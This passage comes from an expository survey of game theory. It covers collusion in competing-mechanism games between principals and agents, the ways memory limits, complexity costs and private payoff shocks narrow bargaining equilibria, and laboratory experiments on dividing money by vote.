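| **Principal 1 plays A** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Principal 1 plays B** | 1, −1 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Principal 1 plays C** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Either principal can secure 0 by playing C, and neither can secure more. Both get 1 at (A, A), so a folk theorem would make (A, A) an equilibrium outcome. But principal 2 can commit to B and get 2 unless principal 1 responds with B or C. Only agent 1 can tell principal 1 about the deviation, and agent 1 prefers principal 1 to play A when principal 2 plays B. Agent 1 therefore sends the usual message, and the deviation succeeds.

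If all three agents could send messages to principal 1, the other two could outvote agent 1. But not all of them can, and both principals get 0 in every equilibrium, no matter how many messages the agents can choose from.

When each agent deals with only one principal, restoring the usual punishments would require at least three agents per principal, or six for two principals and 30 for ten. These numbers seem small for a large shop, but Attar and colleagues point out that it is hard to guarantee that enough agents will join the right principals after a deviation.

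This objection is less damaging for simple price collusion because buyers benefit from the punishment. Suppose, in the example with three buyers, that buyers can talk only to the seller they buy from, and each seller charges 0 if at least two customers ask for that price and 0.8 otherwise. If seller 2 posts 0.7, all three buyers can still go to seller 1, ask for 0 and get the good free. The objection is more serious when punishing a principal also hurts the agents who have to report the deviation.

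### Telling one agent and not the others

Even when every agent can talk to every principal, a principal can prevent a punishment by telling agents different things. In *Keeping the Agents in the Dark* (Attar, Campioni and colleagues, 2025), principals can commit to sending agents private signals about how their mechanisms will operate. For example, an auctioneer might tell only some bidders the reserve price.

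In one example, two principals have opposite interests. Demand is equally likely to be low or high, and only agents 1 and 2 know which. Principal 2 gets 5 if principal 1 matches its action to demand (A when demand is low, B when it is high) and 6 otherwise. To punish principal 2, the agents must therefore get principal 1 to match demand. All three agents have the same payoffs, which also depend on whether principal 2 chooses C or D.

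| | Principal 2 chooses C | Principal 2 chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| **Low demand, principal 1 plays A (match)** | 8 | 1 |
| **Low demand, principal 1 plays B** | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| **High demand, principal 1 plays B (match)** | 1 | 8 |
| **High demand, principal 1 plays A** | 4.5 | 4.5 |

If everyone knows that principal 2 will choose C, agents 1 and 2 would like principal 1 to play A even when demand is high. But the agents can recommend a rule under which principal 1 plays B whenever agents 1 and 2 give different reports about demand. Then neither can gain by lying alone, and principal 2 gets 5. Without private signals, any payoff from 5 to 5.5 is an equilibrium payoff for principal 2.

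Now suppose principal 2 chooses C with a probability of 60% and tells only agent 1 the result. Agent 1 wants principal 1 to play B when demand is low and the choice is D, and A when demand is high and the choice is C. Principal 1 can match demand every time only by ignoring agent 1. Agent 3 doesn't know the demand, so principal 1 has to rely on agent 2 alone to learn it.

Agent 2 knows only that C is more likely. It expects 5.2 from A and 4.5 from B when demand is low, and 4.5 from A and 3.8 from B when demand is high. Agent 2 therefore always prefers A, so it won't help principal 1 match its action to high demand. Attar and colleagues prove that private signals let principal 2 get at least 5⅙ in every equilibrium, whatever principal 1 offers. Some of the equilibria in Yamashita's theorem therefore disappear once principals can talk to agents privately.

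Private signals can also create equilibria. In a second example, two principals each get 10 if they coordinate their decisions with each other and with something only agent 2 knows, and take a large loss otherwise. The principals have to pass information through the agents, but an agent who understood it would misuse it. In one case, agent 2 could get 5 instead of 3 by lying.

Principal 2 solves this by privately giving each of the two agents a number, 1 or 2. It makes one decision if the numbers match, which happens two-thirds of the time, and another if they differ. An agent can't infer anything about the decision from its own number, but principal 1 learns the decision by combining both agents' reports. The principals can then get 10 every time. This random outcome is incentive compatible and above the principals' thresholds, but they can't achieve it without private signals, however rich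 the agents' messages are. Yamashita's theorem therefore does not extend to random outcomes.

### Attempts to repair the theory

The same 2025 paper offers a replacement for the mechanisms that these examples undermine. Any equilibrium outcome can arise in a game where each principal sends private signals once, and each agent then reports their private information and the signals they received from the other principals. More rounds of communication don't change the set of outcomes, and two agents are enough for the result to hold. Economists therefore know which mechanisms they need to consider, but finding the equilibrium payoffs in a particular market can still be hard.

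Han (2021), in *Robust Equilibria in General Competing Mechanism Games*, obtains a simpler lower bound. Han lets principals influence their own mechanisms while the agents are sending messages, and requires that a deviating principal can't gain however the agents respond to the new offer. The agents need to report only their private information and who deviated. An outcome is then an equilibrium if it is incentive compatible and gives each principal at least a minimax payoff calculated over incentive-compatible rules that use only the agents' private information.

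Han assumes that what an agent gains from one principal doesn't depend on what the others do. This excludes a buyer who wants only one unit of a good that several sellers offer. Han also considers agents whose messages to a principal never depend on what that principal's rivals offer. The equilibria are then the same as if principals asked only for agents' private information. In the example with two sellers, the price would return to zero because seller 1 could no longer respond to a price cut.

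If there is only one agent, no other agents can outvote it. The menu theorem, the starting point of *Decomposing Common Agency (2026)*, then lets us assume that each principal offers a menu and the agent chooses from it. The two sellers therefore cannot collude when they face a single buyer. A seller who wanted to threaten a price of 0 would have to put it on the menu, and the buyer would choose it whether or not the rival had deviated.

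Myerson (1982) introduced a model in which each principal has its own agents, as in Attar and colleagues' second example. Forges, Koessler and Salamanca (2024) show that several versions of the revelation principle hold in this model, so each principal can rely on simpler mechanisms. But the model may have no equilibrium. *Interacting Principal-Agent Games (2026)* explains that a tiny change in one principal's mechanism can give another principal's agents a reason to lie. As a result, in an example of Myerson's, at least one principal always wants to change its mechanism in response to the other's.

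## Limits on memory and complexity, and what people do in experiments

Without binding contracts, most threats in bargaining and search markets depend on people remembering past offers and refusals. Economists who want a single prediction usually assume that players ignore the past. According to Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, economists commonly use such stationary, or Markov, strategies because they are simple, give sharp predictions and isolate the most important incentives. These strategies may also describe people who don't seem to coordinate on past events. But few arguments for them start from what the players would want to do.

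Some economists have looked for such arguments. They let players use any strategy, assume that players also prefer simplicity, have short memories or have small private motives, and ask which equilibria remain.

### A taste for simple plans

Chatterjee and Sabourian (2000), in *Multiperson Bargaining and Strategic Complexity*, study bargaining that requires unanimous agreement among players who always prefer a larger payoff, but choose the simpler of two plans that bring the same payoff. Under their definition of complexity, which Okbay quotes, if two plans are identical except that one sometimes uses information from before the current stage of bargaining, that one is more complex.

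The earlier example with three players, δ = 0.6 and the division (0, 0, 1) shows how this removes a punishment. If player 1 asks for a share, player 2 refuses and collects the whole surplus in the next period. This requires the players to remember who deviated and who is due the reward.

But if everyone follows the plan, player 1 makes the proper proposal, the others accept it, and the game ends. Player 2 gets nothing with or without the memory, so a player 2 who even slightly prefers simplicity will stop keeping track, and the punishment disappears.

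The division (0, 0, 1) can still be an equilibrium, because this part of Chatterjee and Sabourian's analysis uses Nash equilibrium, which allows empty threats. All three players can propose (0, 0, 1) every time, while player 3 refuses any smaller share. These plans need no memory, and similar ones support any other division.

Limits on complexity shorten the possible delay. Chatterjee and Sabourian prove that any agreement among n players must come by period n. With three players, for example, player 1 proposes in periods 1 and 4. To agree in period 4 but not in period 1, at least one player would have to act differently in the two periods, which requires memory that a simpler plan doesn't need.

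With both noise and complexity costs, only the stationary split remains, which is about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.18 in this example. Suppose player 1 occasionally offers (0.3, 0, 0.7) by mistake. Player 3 plans to refuse and get 1 in the next period, but this is worth only 0.6 today. Once such offers can occur, player 3 does better to accept them, and player 1 can then make them on purpose.

However, noise also gives player 2 a reason to remember. If player 1 offered (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) by mistake and the others still kept to the old arrangement, player 2 could refuse 0.4 and collect a reward worth 0.6. It seems that players will forgo such opportunities only if their taste for simplicity, however small, outweighs what they could gain from rare mistakes. That is plausible for a busy person making a small deal, but less so for a government negotiating a treaty.

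The result also depends on how one measures complexity. Economists often describe a plan as a machine and count its states, which are the situations it has to distinguish. Okbay points out that restricting players to machines with finitely many states doesn't remove any splits under unanimity, because Shaked's punishments need only n + 1 states with n players, or four states with three players.

Such limits can even add equilibria. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that players can cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last period if the machines that carry out their strategies have limited numbers of states. Intuitively, a player who can't count up to the last period can't plan to defect in it.

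### Simplicity in markets and wage talks

Complexity costs have more effect in markets where buyers and sellers bargain in pairs. *Bargaining and Markets: Complexity and the Walrasian Outcome* (Sabourian, 2000) adds these costs to Rubinstein and Wolinsky's market, in which any price could be an equilibrium.

In the example with one seller and three buyers, the seller would have refused buyer 2's bid of 0.5, expecting to get 1. But buyer 2 never makes the bid in equilibrium, so traders who prefer simpler plans have no reason to prepare for it. Without this preparation, the seller would accept 0.5, and competition among the buyers would again push the price up.

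Gale and Sabourian (2005), in *Complexity and Competition*, extend the argument to markets where buyers and sellers differ in how much they value the good and a fixed schedule determines who meets whom. When traders dislike complexity at the margin, only competitive outcomes remain.

This conclusion does not follow from assuming Markov strategies alone. In *Markov Equilibria of Dynamic Matching and Bargaining Games* (2002), Gale and Sabourian find a continuum of non-competitive Markov equilibria when traders differ. This is probably because each trade changes who is still in the market, so traders can respond to past trades without remembering them, much as committee members could respond to the current default. A Markov equilibrium in these markets is competitive only if it also satisfies a condition called monotonicity, which is closely related to complexity costs.

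A preference for simplicity can also make outcomes worse. In *Efficiency in Negotiation*, Lee and Sabourian (2005) add this preference to two-person bargaining models that have many equilibria. They start with Busch and Wen's model, in which the players also choose actions while they disagree. With the added preference, players who agree at all do so within the first two periods. This rules out the equilibrium in which a union and a firm settle only after three periods of strikes. If patient players never agree, they must eventually waste almost nothing.

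The split also becomes much more predictable. In the strike example, the wage could be anything from 0.4 to about 0.716. With stationary strategies, a strike has no effect on what happens later. The union therefore loses its bargaining power and never strikes, and the wage stays at 0.4.

Lee and Sabourian consider Luca Anderlini and Leonardo Felli's model, in which two players divide a surplus of 1 and can bargain in each period only if both first pay a fee, say 0.01. If the fee is small, there are many equilibria, from immediate agreement to no agreement at all. If the players also prefer simpler plans, they never pay the fee and never agree.

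Suppose the players ignore the past. The proposer then offers the responder exactly the value of waiting for the next period. A responder who stays away gets the same value and saves the 0.01 fee. So the responder never pays, and the players lose a surplus of 1 to avoid fees totaling 0.02. History-dependent strategies can prevent this by giving the responder a better deal for turning up.

This is a serious objection to treating stationary play as a safe simplification. The equilibria removed by assuming stationary play include the ones the players would most like to keep. Adding a small fee to the wage negotiations has the same effect, so the two sides never sign a contract.

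In ordinary repeated games, by contrast, complexity costs often rule out few payoffs. According to Lee and Sabourian, Dilip Abreu and Ariel Rubinstein found that these costs narrow the set of payoffs in games with two actions per player. In some other games, every payoff above the players' minimums remains possible.

### Remembering only the last period

Another approach is to limit what players can remember. A short memory can make punishments fail because players cannot tell whether a punishment is under way. Okbay illustrates this with an example by Mehmet Barlo and Guilherme Carmona, who call the problem confusion.

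Suppose the players in the first section's Prisoner's Dilemma take turns defecting, so each gets 7 in one period and 0 in the next. If either departs from this pattern, both defect forever and get 1 per period. At δ = 0.9, a player due to get 0 averages 3.3 per period by following the pattern and only 1 by breaking it. With unlimited memory, these strategies are an equilibrium.

If the players remember only the last period, player 1 can end the punishment by cooperating once while player 2 defects. That outcome also occurs in the normal pattern, so in the next period the players can't tell that they were in a punishment, and they return to the pattern. Player 1 again expects 3.3 instead of 1, so the same gain that makes players follow the pattern also makes them abandon the punishment.

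Players can get around a limit on memory if they have many slightly different actions to choose from, because they can use tiny variations in what they do today to record what happened earlier. Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian used this idea in 2009 to prove a folk theorem for repeated games with one-period memory. Offers of money suit this method well, since a proposer who offers 0.3000000021 instead of 0.3 loses almost nothing and can store a long record in the last digits.

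Okbay nevertheless argues that one-period memory leaves only the stationary split in unanimous bargaining. Suppose player 1 could get a better deal in some later period by proposing a division y, which the others would accept. Player 1 could instead propose y at the start. The others would refuse it only if they expected to get more by refusing it at the start than by refusing it later. But the next proposer will remember only that player 1 proposed y and who refused it, and so can't tell the two occasions apart. Player 1 must therefore get the same share every time, and a further step shows that the whole proposal must be the same.

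By contrast, *A one-period memory folk theorem for multilateral bargaining games* (Herings, Meshalkin and Predtetchinski, 2017) proves that sufficiently patient players who recall only the previous and current periods can, in equilibrium, agree immediately on any division or never agree. Their strategies involve no randomization, and their discount factors can differ.

The results probably conflict because Okbay's proof assumes that players accept every equilibrium proposal immediately, whatever has happened before. Subgame perfection doesn't require this, and an equilibrium can include proposals that players expect to fail, so Okbay's argument seems to cover only a narrower class of equilibria. Since Herings and colleagues construct strategies that work, the better conclusion is that one period of memory is enough to keep the whole set of splits.

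### Short memories and small private motives

Bhaskar and colleagues combine limited memory with a second assumption, and this combination removes the history-dependent equilibria. They suppose that each player's payoffs include a small random shock that only that player sees, such as a passing dislike of an offer. An equilibrium is purifiable if some nearby behaviour is still an equilibrium when payoffs include such shocks. The idea goes back to John Harsanyi's work in 1973, and it is appealing because no model captures people's motives exactly.

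Their example is a chain store that faces a new potential competitor in every period. If the competitor stays out, the store gets 1 and the competitor gets 0. If the competitor enters and the store tolerates it, the store gets 0 and the competitor gets 1. If the store instead starts a price war, both get −1. The store remembers everything and has a discount factor of 0.9, but each competitor sees only what happened in the previous period.

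In one equilibrium, nobody ever enters. The store would toss a coin to decide whether to fight any entrant, so a competitor expects a payoff of 0 from entering and is indifferent between entering and staying out. Competitors stay out unless the store tolerated an entrant in the previous period, in which case the next one enters with a probability of about 56%. This makes the store indifferent between fighting and tolerating entry, because fighting lowers its payoff by 1 in the current period but keeps out a competitor who might otherwise enter in the next.

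The competitors respond to the past even though the store treats them the same way whatever has happened. They can do this only because they don't care whether they enter. Once each player has small private shocks, almost nobody is exactly indifferent, and the equilibrium falls apart in three steps:

1. Tomorrow's competitor won't know what happened yesterday. The store therefore has no reason to let yesterday's events affect how it treats today's competitor.
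2. Today's competitor can expect the same treatment whatever happened yesterday, and so has no reason to respond to yesterday's events either.
3. The same is true of every later competitor, so fighting today can't keep anyone out tomorrow. The store tolerates everyone, and everyone enters.

Bhaskar and colleagues prove that only Markov equilibria are purifiable in any game where only one player moves at a time and everyone, except possibly one player, has a limited memory. An earlier version, *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Infinite Horizon Perfect Information Games*, reaches the same conclusion for players who see everything but base their strategies on a limited number of past periods. The games it covers include standard bargaining models.

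When responders in unanimous bargaining answer in turn, this test would leave only the stationary split. The punishments in this game depend on indifferent players accepting a share of zero, and a player who privately enjoyed refusing, even slightly, would refuse. The one-period strategies of Herings and colleagues should therefore fail the test, although they are subgame perfect.

This seems the best argument for stationary strategies, because it doesn't require players to value simplicity for its own sake. But it doesn't apply when people move simultaneously, because two players can then each respond to the past just because they expect the other to. So it doesn't cover committees that vote all at once or brokers who make competing offers.

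The assumption about memory is also demanding, because it allows at most one player to have a long memory. Bhaskar and colleagues argue that even a company is a series of managers who each know only recent events. But a new manager can read old contracts and emails, and a union and a firm may both keep good records. The argument then doesn't rule out strategies that depend on the distant past. Bhaskar and colleagues also suspect that these strategies are fragile and may fail if players see slightly different versions of what happened.

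### Dividing money in the laboratory

Experiments can show which of the many possible divisions people choose. Guillaume Fréchette, John Kagel and Steven Lehrer published an early test of Baron and Ferejohn's model in 2003. Groups of five divided $25 by majority vote, and the money shrank by a fifth after each failed round. If subjects used stationary strategies, the proposer would keep $17, give two others $4 each and leave the last two with nothing.

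When members couldn't amend proposals, subjects came to leave two people out, as the stationary equilibrium predicts. But proposers shared fairly evenly with their partners, keeping more for themselves by a much smaller margin than the predicted $17 to $4. Neither the stationary prediction nor an equal division of $5 each describes these results well.

In 2014, Marina Agranov and Chloe Tergiman reported an experiment in which members of a group could send each other messages before the proposal. Proposers took a larger share than they did without messages, and the results were closer to the stationary prediction. Members used private messages to compete for a place in the majority by telling the proposer how little they would accept. Communication mostly helped proposers in this way, though one might have expected it to help the group organize punishments for greedy proposers.

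Under unanimity, a proposer can't play members off against each other in this way. Luis Miller and Christoph Vanberg compared the two rules in groups of three in 2013. Proposals failed more often under unanimity, and the divisions were more equal. But equal divisions are weak evidence of whether subjects used stationary strategies, because with three players and randomly chosen proposers, the stationary shares at δ = 0.9 are already close to equal, at 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30.

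Experiments in which a group makes a series of decisions are more informative. David Baron, Renee Bowen and Salvatore Nunnari (2017) studied committees in which each decision stayed in force until the members replaced it. Coalitions formed more often and lasted longer when members could communicate. More coalitions included the whole committee when everyone could read the messages, and more were bare majorities when members could write to each other privately. The voting rules and payoffs were the same in both cases, so the type of communication seems to have influenced which arrangement the members settled on.

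Agranov, Cotton and Tergiman (2020) had groups divide a budget repeatedly. In one version, a random draw chose the proposer in each period. In the other, a proposer stayed in power as long as a majority supported them. The stationary equilibrium predicts the same outcomes in both versions, but subjects formed more stable coalitions and divided the money less equally when proposers could stay in power. Its predictions failed in both versions. Of these experiments, this one gives the clearest sign that people respond to how others have treated them.

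### What the divisions can and cannot show

These results are evidence against the stationary prediction, but hardly against the folk theorem. With five members, majority-rule punishments can support any division of the money as an equilibrium if δ is at least 0.75. In the $25 experiment δ was 0.8, so no division that subjects chose could have contradicted the folk theorem.

Fairly even divisions don't show that subjects feared punishment, since subjects may have disliked unequal ones. But a dislike of inequality doesn't easily explain the results either. Maria Montero showed in 2007 that if everyone is fully rational and dislikes inequality, the proposer's advantage can be even larger than among selfish players. One reason is that being left out of the majority becomes more painful, so members are willing to accept less to be included.

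A better test would look at what happens after a greedy proposal fails. In a group of five, a proposer who chooses two partners at random leaves out each other member half the time. If the next proposer leaves out the greedy member much more often than that, it suggests history-dependent punishment. Experimenters could also compare how members vote on the same offer after different histories, because stationary strategies require the same vote each time.

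Even then, subjects might retaliate out of anger rather than as part of a plan. In the equilibrium strategies, members refuse a greedy proposal because they expect a larger share in the next round. An experimenter would therefore also have to ask subjects what they expect to get if they refuse, ideally paying them for accurate answers, and check whether those who refuse expect more than they were offered.
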